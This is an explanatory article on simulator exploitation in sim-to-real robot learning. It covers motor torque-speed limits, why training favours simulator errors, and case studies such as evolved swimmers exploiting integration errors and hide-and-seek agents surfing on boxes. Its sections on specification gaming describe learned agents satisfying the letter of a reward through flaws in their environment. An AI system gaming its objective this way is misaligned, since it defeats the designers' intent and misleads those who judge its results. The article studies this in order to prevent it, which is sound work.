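# Simulator exploitation and joint torque limits in sim-to-real robot learning

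## Simulated robots, learned policies and the limits of real motors

Sim-to-real robot learning means training a robot's control program, called a policy, in a physics simulator and then running it on the physical robot. The policy turns sensor readings into commands for the robot's joints. Walking robots, racing drones and robot hands have all learned skills this way. The method depends on the simulated body behaving roughly like the real one, but the two often differ in how strong and how fast their joints are. A simulated joint can produce whatever torque, or turning force, the simulator's settings permit, while a real actuator (the motor, gearbox and drive electronics that turn a joint) can produce only a limited amount, and less as the joint speeds up.

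If the simulator's settings allow more torque than the real motors can produce, training can settle on movements the robot is too weak to perform. This is one form of simulator exploitation, in which a policy earns reward through simulated behaviour that the real robot cannot reproduce. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and that running such a policy on hardware can endanger the robot and people nearby.

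### Training by trial and error

Policies are usually trained with reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action. For a legged robot, the observation might include the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body and the walking speed the operator wants. The engineer writes a reward function that scores each result with a single number. For walking, this is typically a weighted sum that adds points for matching the requested speed and subtracts points for slipping feet, jerky commands or large torques. An episode is one attempt, from a starting pose until time runs out or the robot falls.

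Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and E is the average over many episodes. Many implementations also give later rewards slightly less weight. The policy is usually a neural network. The algorithm runs it with some randomness in its actions, then adjusts the network so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, a 2024 survey by Ha, Lee and colleagues, names proximal policy optimisation as the most popular algorithm for legged robots. This algorithm keeps each adjustment small.

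Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous running, with falls, wear and a person standing by to reset the machine. Simulation is faster. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, ran 400 simulated copies of the KAIST Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot built for running, in parallel. Each episode lasted four seconds with a decision every hundredth of a second, so one round of learning used 160,000 decisions, or nearly 27 minutes of robot time. Training took about six hours on one workstation.

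Every reward in that sum comes from simulated motion, so the real robot's abilities affect J only if somebody has built them into the simulator's physics or the reward.

### One step of a physics engine

A physics engine is the software that computes how simulated bodies move under forces, joints and contacts. MuJoCo, which Google DeepMind maintains, is a widely used one, and the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation gives the equation at its centre:

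M a + c = τ + Jᵀf

M is the robot's inertia as felt at its joints, and a is the list of joint accelerations. The term c collects gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself, such as centrifugal force. On the right, τ holds the torques applied at the joints, including those of the actuators, and Jᵀf holds the contact forces translated into joint terms. (This J is a matrix, unrelated to the total reward above.)

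At each step the engine works out where every body is from the joint angles, detects collisions, computes the actuator torques and solves for the contact forces. Once it has those, the acceleration follows by rearrangement, and the engine moves the clock forward by a small time step h:

new speed = speed + h × acceleration

new angle = angle + h × new speed

Then it starts again. A shorter step generally gives a more accurate and stable simulation, and a slower one.

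Contact is the difficult part of the computation, and engines approximate it in different ways. Torque enters the equation only as a number, τ, on the right-hand side, and the equation holds equally well for 6 N m and 6,000 N m. (The newton metre, N m, is the unit of torque; holding a 6 kg weight at the end of a one-metre bar takes about 60 N m.) The equation does not include a battery, motor windings or overheating, so limits of that kind have to come from an actuator model, meaning the equations or neural network that convert a command into simulated joint torque before the engine uses it. Some ready-made actuator models are recent. MuJoCo gained a dedicated DC motor actuator only in version 3.7.0, which MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 14 April. Before that, users who wanted a realistic motor curve had to assemble one from general-purpose settings or write custom code.

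### From the policy's output to a torque

Most policies for legged robots do not output torques. They output a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts the target into a torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − joint angle) − Kd × joint speed

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller sets a joint's torque using two gains. The stiffness, Kp, pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the damping, Kd, resists motion. On the Hound, Shin and colleagues set Kp to 50 N m per radian and Kd to 1.0 N m per radian per second. A joint at rest 0.4 radians (23 degrees) short of its target therefore gets 20 N m of torque. If it is already moving towards the target at 5 rad/s, it gets 15 N m.

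The policy and the controller can run at different rates. Ha and colleagues give typical figures of 50 new targets a second from the policy and 1,000 new torques a second from the controller. They also point out that the joint never reaches the target during the motion, which surprises people who know industrial robot arms. The target works as an indirect torque command. When a policy needs a large torque, it can place the target far beyond where the joint will go. With the Hound's gains, a target two radians away produces 100 N m, and the formula doesn't limit the torque. The policy outputs only target angles, so finding the torques they imply requires putting them through the formula with the measured angles and speeds.

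In simulation, the torque computed by the formula enters the equation of motion, usually after torque clipping, which limits it to the largest value the simulator allows at that moment. On the robot, the drive electronics must supply the current needed to produce the same torque, and whether they can do so depends on how fast the motor is already turning.

### Why a motor loses torque as it spins faster

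The torque τ of an electric motor is approximately proportional to the current i through its windings: τ = Kt × i, where Kt is the torque constant. When the rotor is still, the full supply voltage V drives current through the windings' resistance R, so the current is V/R.

A turning motor is also a generator. The relative motion of magnets and windings induces a voltage that opposes the supply, the back-EMF (for electromotive force), and it grows in proportion to the speed ω. Engineers write it as ω/Kv, where Kv is the speed constant. Only the remainder, V − ω/Kv, can push current through the windings. Once the current has settled, the voltages balance as follows, in the form that Shin and colleagues use:

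V = (R/Kt) τ + ω/Kv

Solving for torque gives

τ = (Kt/R) × (V − ω/Kv)

At zero speed this is the stall torque, τ_stall = Kt V/R. The torque falls to zero when the back-EMF equals the supply voltage, which happens at the no-load speed ω₀ = Kv V. Writing the equation in terms of those two points removes the electrical constants:

τ = τ_stall × (1 − ω/ω₀)

At full voltage, the motor's torque limit falls in a straight line from stall torque at zero speed to zero torque at no-load speed. The drive electronics can apply less voltage, so the motor can also operate below the line. A gearbox with ratio N multiplies the torque by N and divides the speed by N, so the limit at the joint is also a straight line, apart from losses. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* puts the efficiency of real gearboxes at roughly 70 to 90 per cent.

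The left end of the line is mostly unusable, however. Current heats the windings at a rate of i²R, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat, and at stall none of the electrical power becomes motion. Shelton (2015), in lecture slides on DC motors, calls stall torque a test parameter and warns against expecting it in continuous use. Usable torque therefore also has a cap that is the same at every speed. According to NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope*, a note on the PhysX physics engine, this cap is the smallest of the torque produced by the controller's maximum current, the torque the motor can bear, and the torque the gear can bear.

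The torque cap depends on how long the effort lasts. Motor datasheets distinguish a continuous current, which the motor can carry indefinitely, from a peak current, which is strictly short-term and typically 5 to 10 times higher, according to Google DeepMind. Shin and colleagues describe their motor's peak torque as a recommended ceiling that keeps the windings from burning out. A motor can exceed this ceiling for a moment, at some risk. Back-EMF sets the slope, and the motor cannot exceed that limit however much heat it tolerates.

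The sloping line and the flat cap together bound the torque-speed envelope, the set of torque and speed pairs that a real actuator can reach.

### A joint at 15 radians per second

Take an invented joint with a stall torque of 100 N m, a no-load speed of 20 rad/s (a little over three turns a second) and a cap of 60 N m. The cap meets the slope where

100 × (1 − ω/20) = 60

which gives ω = 8 rad/s. Below that speed the cap decides how much torque is available, and above it the slope does.

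Now suppose the simulator has constant limits: 60 N m of torque, at any speed up to 20 rad/s. This is a common arrangement. As Shin and colleagues point out, URDF, a standard file format for describing robots, stores one fixed torque limit and one fixed speed limit for each joint, which makes the permitted region a rectangle. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so the two versions of the joint compare like this when they drive the motion:

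| Joint speed | Constant limits | Real envelope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rad/s | 60 N m, 0 W | 60 N m, 0 W |
| 8 rad/s | 60 N m, 480 W | 60 N m, 480 W |
| 10 rad/s | 60 N m, 600 W | 50 N m, 500 W |
| 15 rad/s | 60 N m, 900 W | 25 N m, 375 W |
| 20 rad/s | 60 N m, 1,200 W | 0 N m, 0 W |

At 15 rad/s, the simulated joint can deliver 60 N m, or 900 W, while the real one can deliver only 25 N m, or 375 W. A motor with a straight torque-speed line produces its maximum power at half its no-load speed. For this motor, that is 500 W at 10 rad/s, so it cannot produce 900 W at any speed. Each limit in the simulator's settings is correct on its own, since the real joint can reach 60 N m and can reach 20 rad/s unloaded, but the simulator wrongly allows both at once.

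Up to 8 rad/s there is no error at all, and a robot whose joints stay that slow loses nothing to the simpler limit.

When a joint brakes, its torque opposes the motion, and the back-EMF helps to drive the current instead of opposing it. The DC motor formula in Newton, another physics engine, covers this case. At 15 rad/s, the sloping boundary for braking torque is at 175 N m, far above the cap, so the joint can brake with the full 60 N m, although it can accelerate with only 25 N m at that speed.

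The envelope also changes with battery voltage. If the voltage sags by 10 per cent under load, stall torque drops to 90 N m and no-load speed to 18 rad/s. The torque available at 15 rad/s falls from 25 N m to 15 N m, a 40 per cent loss at a speed where the motor had little torque to begin with. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries because their behaviour is so nonlinear and depends on their history.

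### The sim-to-real gap and the settings that can widen it

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the real robot. Usage varies, and some authors apply the phrase to the mismatch between the simulator and the world. Aljalbout and colleagues keep the two ideas apart. They call the mismatch between the environments the reality gap, and define a performance gap for a given policy π:

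G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where the two terms are the policy's expected total reward in simulation and in reality. The distinction matters for torque limits because the same faulty simulator can produce a tiny gap for one policy and a ruinous one for another. With the joint above, a slow walk that never exceeds 8 rad/s would show no gap from this cause, while a sprint might not survive the transfer. It also follows that a simulator need not be perfect, provided the policy tolerates the errors that remain.

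Bao and colleagues observe that simulators often treat actuators as perfect torque sources, and they count the neglected limits and lags among the main reasons why policies that look stable in simulation fail on hardware. Torque is not the only suspect, though. Work on a dexterous robot hand in *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) names four main gaps, with contact physics and perception on the list beside actuator dynamics. Within the engine, these settings can each make a simulated robot more capable than the real one:

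- Torque limit. It may be too high, or right at standstill and wrong at speed. It may also be missing: in Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators*, the actuator documentation of a robot-learning framework, the default is infinity when neither the robot's file nor the user supplies a value.
- Speed limit. Set above the real no-load speed, it lets a joint drive itself faster than the motor could ever turn it.
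- Contact. Simulated feet and floors can grip, bounce or press into each other in ways that real materials do not.
- Friction. Too much of it under the foot gives grip that the floor will not provide, and too little inside the joint leaves torque that a real gearbox would have absorbed.
- Delay. A simulated torque can appear the instant the controller computes it, while real electronics and communication take time.
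- Armature. This is the motor rotor's inertia as felt at the joint, and it grows with the square of the gear ratio. A rotor of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 10:1 gearbox adds 0.01 kg m², which is comparable to the inertia of a light lower leg. With armature at zero, the same torque accelerates the joint faster than it should, so a simulated leg can be too quick even when its torque limit is right.

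## Why training exploits torque that the real robot lacks

A small error in one of these settings often makes the policy more than slightly wrong. Training tries an enormous number of variations on a policy and keeps those that score well. A variation can score well because it would work on the real robot or because the simulator models it incorrectly.

### How selection favours flattering errors

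Split a policy's simulated return into two parts:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

Here e(π) is the simulator's error for policy π. Its absolute value is the performance gap G(π), and it is positive when the policy does better in simulation than it would on the robot.

Training compares policies only by J_sim. If two policies would do equally well on the robot, training keeps the one with the larger e because it scores higher. Training also keeps a policy that would do worse on the robot if its e is larger by more than the difference in real return. So the simulator tends to overestimate the return of the policies that training keeps, even if its errors average zero over all the policies that training could have tried.

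The more candidates training searches, the more the best simulated score overstates performance on the robot. Suppose every candidate would earn exactly 100 points on the robot, and the simulator adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. In simulation, a candidate picked at random scores 100 on average, the best of ten about 115, and the best of a thousand about 132.

Reinforcement learning adjusts one network in small steps that raise J_sim, rather than drawing independent candidates like this. The slope of J_sim is the slope of J_real plus the slope of e, so each step follows both. Early in training, gains in real skill probably dominate, because a robot that can't yet stand can improve a lot by learning to. Once real improvements become scarce, a larger share of the remaining gain may lie in e.

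When the simulator's torque limit is too high, the errors don't average zero. The simulated robot can do everything the real one can and more, so, other things being equal, the best simulated return is at least as high as the best real return. A policy that stays inside the real torque-speed envelope has no error from this source. Among the policies that go outside it, training discards those that gain nothing from the extra torque and keeps those that gain a lot. A limit that is too low does less harm, because the policy leaves some of the robot's strength unused but its movements stay feasible. A reward penalty on large torques discourages exploitation of a limit that is too high, but the policy still benefits from exploiting it whenever the extra speed or height adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

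### The simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the argument. They treat the robot's physical parameters (masses, friction, delays and so on) as unknown, and write them together as ξ, a random draw from some distribution. The engineer samples n sets of parameters, builds a simulator from each, and trains on the average return over all of them, Ĵₙ(π). The simulation optimisation bias is

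b = E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max E[ J(π, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where both maxima run over all policies. The first term is the score at the end of a perfect training run, averaged over the luck of which simulators the engineer happened to draw. The second is the best average return that any single policy could achieve over the whole distribution. The bias can't be negative, because the winner on a given set of simulators scores at least as well on that set as any other policy does, including the policy that is best overall.

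An invented example shows where the excess comes from. A robot's motors are equally likely to be strong or weak. A walk scores 10 points either way, while a sprint scores 16 with strong motors and 0 with weak ones, for an average of 8. The best expected score is therefore 10, from walking. An engineer with a single simulator guesses "strong" half the time, trains a sprint and gets a simulated score of 16. Otherwise the engineer guesses "weak", trains a walk and gets 10. The average simulated score is 13, which is 3 too high even though the guess about the motors was unbiased. With two independently drawn simulators, the sprint has the higher average score only when both have strong motors, which happens one time in four, so the average simulated score drops to 11.5.

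Muratore and his co-authors prove that, in general, the expected bias never grows as the number of simulators rises. They use this result to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm estimates how far a candidate policy falls short of the best policy for a set of sampled simulators, and stops once that estimate is small enough. On real hardware, policies trained this way balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart without further training.

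The proof assumes that the real robot is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. A torque limit copied from an optimistic datasheet breaks that assumption by making every simulated robot too strong, and averaging over a thousand of them does not reduce the error. The theorem establishes that unbiased guesses about the hardware lead to optimistic scores even without an overly generous torque limit.

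### Longer training, worse robots

*Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence that real performance can fall while simulated performance rises, though in a rather different kind of robot. The experiment used a swarm of 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that had to gather on one of two black circles on the floor of a walled arena. The score was the share of robots on the more crowded circle after four minutes. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the 50 numbers in the neural network that drove each robot by scoring a population of candidates, keeping the best and varying them at random. It tested 100 networks ten times each per iteration, so a full run of 256 iterations took 256,000 simulated trials.

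The team repeated the whole process 30 times and saved the best network at iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They ran each saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm. Between iterations 64 and 256, the average simulated score rose while the average real score fell, and both changes were significant at the 95 per cent level. Birattari and his co-authors call this overdesign, by analogy with overfitting in machine learning, and suggest that stopping early might help.

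They also call the result preliminary, since it covers one design method and one task. The experiment used wheeled robots moving around an arena, which is very different from a legged robot working near its motors' torque limits, and it doesn't identify which simulator errors the later networks relied on. Still, the falling real score is hard to explain without something like the selection argument. It is also evidence against treating a rising simulated score as a sign that a policy is becoming more ready for hardware.

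### Model error, software faults and permissive settings

A simulator can be wrong in several ways, and the repair depends on which one applies.

Ordinary model error is unavoidable. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace it to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, badly estimated parameters, and the division of continuous time into steps. They give friction as an example of an effect that is hard to model. Simulators often underestimate it, and a policy trained with too little friction can send commands too weak to get the real robot moving. This failure can occur without the policy exploiting the simulator, because the commands were reasonable for the friction it was trained with.

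Some ordinary simulator errors change with the robot's state. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) includes unmodelled friction, torque limits and latency among these, and treats them separately from constants such as armature. Correcting a single number may not remove such an error.

A software fault is a mistake in the engine that makes the simulated motion violate the physics the engine is supposed to compute. With a permissive setting, the engine follows its configuration correctly, but the configuration allows something the real machine can't do. A torque limit of 60 N m at every speed is a permissive setting. Bug reports won't reveal the problem, and copying the limit into another simulator reproduces it. Finding it requires comparing the simulation with the real actuator.

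The distinction between faults and settings is sometimes unclear, since a torque limit may be too high because somebody estimated it badly. But of two well-known cases, one is fairly clearly a fault and the other a setting.

### Swimmers that drew energy from integration errors

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Their bodies and controllers evolved together, and each generation was bred from the creatures that swam, walked or jumped best in simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that the simulator at first used a simple Euler method to step motion forward in time. This worked for ordinary movement, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy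 and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A simulator's integration method can add energy that no motor supplied. The simplest form of Euler's method moves a part using its old speed and then updates the speed. For a part oscillating on a frictionless spring at ω radians per second, each step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω², when the energy should stay constant. With a step of 0.01 seconds, an oscillation at 1 rad/s gains about 1 per cent in energy over a second, too little to notice. At 10 rad/s, the energy grows 2.7-fold in a second. Engines that update the speed first and then move the part using the new speed, as MuJoCo does, largely avoid this drift.

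Sims's jumpers exploited a simpler fault in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims patched these faults, and the creatures then evolved other ways of moving that obeyed physical laws. His page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a reel of outtakes.

The published version of Sims's system capped each joint's strength in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it connected. Such a cap does not stop energy from entering through the integrator or the collision code. Cheney and co-workers later evolved soft robots that exploited another such source of energy, also described in the 2018 collection. Their simulator chose its time step according to the number of cells in the body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long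 that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The corrective force then pushed the cells back out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots across the floor.

Another of Sims's failures looks similar but came from a flaw in the reward. When he scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, he got tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would fall just as fast, so a more accurate simulator would not have fixed the problem.

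### Agents that surfed on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. At each moment, the seekers earned a point if they could see any hider, and otherwise the hiders earned a point. The playground held boxes, ramps and walls, and the agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

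After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders had begun dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected no new strategies after that, but at 380 million episodes the seekers started to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

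A real robot could not ride a box like this. A person standing on a crate can't slide it by pulling on it, because the crate pulls back equally hard and the two forces cancel. Something has to push against the floor. In the game, the move command applied a force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it and tried to move slid away with the box. That force had no physical source, much like the surplus torque in a simulated joint whose limit is set too high.

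By Baker and colleagues' account, the movement action that made surfing possible worked as designed, and MuJoCo computed the consequences correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, therefore seems wrong to describe the surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. "Bug" fits better for another trick the paper recounts, in which hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle and it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. A still earlier version of the game had no outer boundary, and the hiders won every time by grabbing a wall and running backwards behind it forever. That too was a permissive setting, and the team fixed it by enclosing the space and penalising agents that strayed too far outside. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its post on the project that agents quite often exploit an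 environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

Surfing took more than three times as many episodes to appear as the ramp defence, so a team that had stopped training at 200 million episodes would probably have seen nothing suspicious and concluded that the move command was harmless.

### A jump with twice the force

Box-surfing is easy to spot on a video. A joint with too much torque may produce a movement that looks athletic and entirely plausible.

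Take an invented 10 kg robot that crouches and then pushes off through 0.2 m of leg travel. Its weight is 98 N. If the legs push with an average force F over a distance d, the work left over after lifting the body becomes height, and the robot rises after take-off by

height = d × (F / weight − 1)

This gives a height of 0.41 m with 300 N and 1.02 m with 600 N. Doubling the force multiplies the height by about 2.5 because 98 N of each force only supports the robot's weight. Average power roughly triples, from about 430 W to about 1,340 W, because the stronger push does twice the work in less time.

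Suppose the real legs can produce 300 N, the simulator allows 600 N, and the reward increases with jump height. Training then produces the higher jump and fits the whole movement to it, including when the legs tuck and when they extend for landing. The table assumes constant force and compares that jump with two possible outcomes on the robot.

| | Simulation, 600 N | Robot, 300 N, full push | Robot, 300 N, legs tucked on the simulated schedule |
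|---|---|---|---|
| Length of push | 0.089 s | 0.141 s | 0.089 s |
| Speed at take-off | 4.5 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Rise after take-off | 1.02 m | 0.41 m | 0.17 m |
| Time until back at take-off height | 0.91 s | 0.58 s | 0.37 s |

In the bad case, shown in the right-hand column, the simulated robot has left the ground at 0.089 seconds, while the real one has covered only 8 cm of its 20 cm push. If the real robot tucks its legs at that moment, it misses most of the push and rises 17 cm.

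A policy responds to sensor readings, so it may well keep pushing until the legs are straight. The robot then rises 0.41 m, the most it could have achieved, but it lands a third of a second earlier than it did in training, possibly with its legs still tucked. If the task was to land on a 0.8 m platform, it hits the side. The sensor readings during the push also differ from those in training. At 8 cm into the push, the simulated body was moving at 2.8 m/s and the real one at 1.8 m/s. The network still produces commands for that combination of position and speed, but they may never have been tested in training.

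Training with the correct limit would have produced a 0.41 m jump and a landing suited to that height. The exploiting policy instead attempts a jump that the robot is too weak to perform, so the robot also fails to make the jump that it had the strength for.

Real legs would not push with a constant force during a jump, because the torque a motor can produce falls with speed. The leg joints usually turn fastest just before take-off, so a simulator with the right torque at standstill can model the start of the push correctly but get the end badly wrong. Slow walking doesn't need such a push, and how much this effect reduces real robots' performance has to be measured.

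### Does the real world make simulator faults irrelevant?

One objection to these examples is that an exploit that depends on a collision bug can't work on a real robot, because reality has no collision bugs. Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors at DeepMind raise this objection in a post on specification gaming, their term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* makes the related point that in robotics, the difference between simulator and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour.

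Krakovna and her co-authors reply that the underlying problem is a mistaken task description, not the bug itself. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count the training environment as part of the task description, along with the reward, so they think the designers described the task wrongly by making a false assumption about the simulator's physics. This can also happen without a simulator. For example, the designers of a system that optimises road traffic might wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. Krakovna and her co-authors add that designers mostly don't make such assumptions explicitly, because the detail never occurred to them. Dharna and colleagues say something similar about constraints that people respect out of common sense and therefore never write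 into the environment, and they document the same behaviour in simulators that are themselves neural networks.

Simulator exploits seem to matter for real robots even when the hardware cannot reproduce them, as with surfing on a box. The engineer copies the policy onto the robot, and the policy still issues the commands it learned, whether or not the physics that made them succeed in simulation is present. When the exploit relies on a wrong torque limit, the false assumption is written as a number in the robot's description file.

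The reply is weaker as practical guidance, because a notion of task description broad enough to include the simulator's physics also includes every misjudged friction coefficient, which gives an engineer little help in deciding where to look. Krakovna and her co-authors also ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them. A policy trained entirely in simulation cannot correct them, because it receives no measurements from a real motor. The researchers expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a worse one would miss. A torque limit that caused no trouble under one training set-up can therefore cause problems under a better one, even if the robot and its description file are unchanged.

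## Deciding whether torque limits matter for the task

Surplus torque in a simulator harms a policy only if the policy uses it. Several teams have compared policies trained with and without realistic limits, and the harm they found depends largely on how close the task brings the motors to their torque-speed limits. The clearest comparison tests one robot at a range of speeds.

### The Hound at increasing speeds

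Shin and colleagues trained the KAIST Hound to run in a simulator that ignored the motors' envelope, which they call the motor operating region. They then tested the policy in simulation, both as trained and with every torque clipped to the envelope. The robot accelerated from rest at 1 m/s², and once its speed had settled, the team averaged the reward over three seconds. The difference between the two averages is the reward lost to the real limits at that speed.

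Below 3 m/s, clipping the torques did not reduce the reward, because every torque the policy commanded was already inside the envelope. From 4 m/s, clipping lowered the reward, and the loss grew with speed. The curve looked similar when the team left out the reward terms that depend on foot contact, which are hard to estimate on the real robot.

Only the torque limits differed between the two conditions, so the comparison isolates their effect well. However, it was done entirely in simulation, and a lower reward could mean either a slightly untidy gait or a fall.

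To measure the loss on the real Hound, the team raised a treadmill's speed in steps of 0.5 m/s and counted a speed as achieved if the robot held it for ten seconds. The policy trained without the limits reached 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s, while one trained with them reached 6.5 m/s. Both could run at 6.5 m/s in their own simulations, so the simulated top speed did not reveal this difference. The policies also differed in how far real reward fell short of simulated reward. Above 3.5 m/s, this shortfall kept growing for the policy trained without limits and levelled off for the other.

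Shin and colleagues also removed two other features of their design, one at a time. Without a reward for a symmetrical gait, which shares the load among the legs, the Hound reached 6.0 m/s. With its original, heavier feet, it reached 5.5 m/s. Ignoring the motor limits therefore slowed the robot more than either of these changes. The team reports only the best speed for each version, not the spread over repeated training runs, but a difference of four speed steps is probably too large to be due to chance.

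These figures come from the 2023 preprint. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine published the article in June 2025 under a new title that mentions "motor operating region constraints", according to the magazine's listing page *Quadrupedal robots* (2025).

### How much a better motor model adds

The Hound experiment compares a realistic limit with none. An engineer may also want to know whether a more exact motor model is worth the trouble. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, tested this with BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot made for sprinting. They trained policies with three versions of the motor limits:

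- constant limits on torque and speed, which form a rectangle
- a simplified DC motor, whose available torque falls with speed
- a refined model, which also includes the voltage lost to magnetic coupling at high speed and the drop in torque per amp at high current.

They varied the training commands as well. Some policies received target speeds drawn from the whole range, from 2 m/s backwards to 12 m/s forwards. Others received targets within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed, so that training never demanded an impossible jump in speed. The top speeds were as follows:

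| Motor limits in training | Targets from the whole range | Targets near the current speed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.4 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| Simplified DC motor | not reported | 11.7 m/s |
| Refined model | 11.0 m/s | 12.4 m/s |

All the speeds in the table come from simulation. Tao and colleagues trained the policies in Isaac Gym and measured the speeds in MuJoCo, a second simulator.

In the right-hand column, replacing constant limits with the simplified motor model adds 0.7 m/s, and replacing that with the refined model adds another 0.7 m/s. The constant-limit policy also rocked more, scoring 21 per cent higher for pitching and rolling than the refined policy. Tao and colleagues explain that training exploits the part of the rectangle that a real motor can't reach, so when the test clips the torque, the robot lacks power and begins to oscillate.

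Changing the target speeds produced gains about as large as those from replacing constant limits with the refined motor model, which added 1.6 m/s in one column and 1.4 m/s in the other. A slow policy may therefore have a training problem that changing the motor model won't fix.

The MuJoCo test applied what the team calls realistic dynamic constraints, presumably including the refined motor limits. If so, the refined policy had an advantage, because it was tested under the limits it had trained with. The test is still fair to the extent that the refined model describes the real motors, and outdoor measurements of torque and speed agreed closely with the simulation, even for the hind-leg motors working near their limits. This agreement supports the model in general but doesn't establish that the last 0.7 m/s would appear on hardware, because the team reports real runs only for the full method.

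On concrete, BlackPanther2 ran 100 m in 11.67 seconds and peaked at 11.65 m/s. On a treadmill, it reached 13.2 m/s, with its safety tethers slack at top speed. Each is the highest speed reported for a four-legged robot in that setting. The treadmill speed exceeds the 12.4 m/s reached in MuJoCo, so the simulated speed is not an upper limit for the real robot.

### Why a table of top speeds proves little

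Tao and colleagues also compare robots' top speeds in simulation and outdoors, and argue from this that precise motor limits improve transfer. Their list includes the Hound, two other learning projects (Margolis et al., 2022, and Mishra et al., 2025), the older hydraulic robot WildCat, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. The last column here is outdoor speed divided by simulated speed.

| Robot or project | Simulated | Outdoors | Ratio |
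|---|---|---|---|
| WildCat | not reported | 8.89 m/s | – |
| Margolis and co-workers | 5.7 m/s | 3.9 m/s | 68% |
| Mishra and co-workers | 6.7 m/s | 4.1 m/s | 61% |
| Hound | 6.5 m/s | 5.9 m/s | 91% |
| Spot | not reported | 5.2 m/s | – |
| BlackPanther2 | 12.4 m/s | 11.65 m/s | 94% |

The two robots with carefully modelled motor limits keep over 90 per cent of their simulated speed in the real world, and the other two keep less than 70 per cent. But only four projects have both simulated and real speeds to compare, and they also differed in their robots, rewards and training methods.

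Changing the running surface also moves each robot's ratio by about ten percentage points, even with the same motor model. The Hound ran at 6.5 m/s on a treadmill and 5.9 m/s on a urethane athletics track, and Shin and colleagues suspect that the soft track slowed it down. Using the treadmill speed, the Hound's ratio would be 100 per cent and BlackPanther2's would be 106 per cent.

Test protocols differed too. BlackPanther2's simulated speed comes from a second simulator with a fixed acceleration limit, while the other figures come from each project's own publication. The Hound could run at 6.5 m/s in simulation whether or not it was trained with motor limits. The treadmill ablation on the Hound is much stronger evidence than the table.

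Spot's row has no simulated speed, but *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a torque mismatch. When the team first put a learned policy on the robot, they measured less torque than they expected, and the legs swung forward too slowly. They fitted the simulator's joint friction and torque-speed limits to data from the robot, then retrained. The new policy ran at 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of Spot's standard controller. Because they changed friction and torque limits together, the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the limits.

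### Short bursts, landings and slow walking

Top speed is only one way to approach the envelope. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a project on acrobatics, compared several training fixes on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The team started with a policy trained to imitate a library of motions, then trained a second network to correct its commands. They added three things to the correction stage, one after another: torque-speed limits, wider domain randomisation (varying the simulator's physical parameters so that the policy tolerates errors in them), and a penalty on hard braking by the motors.

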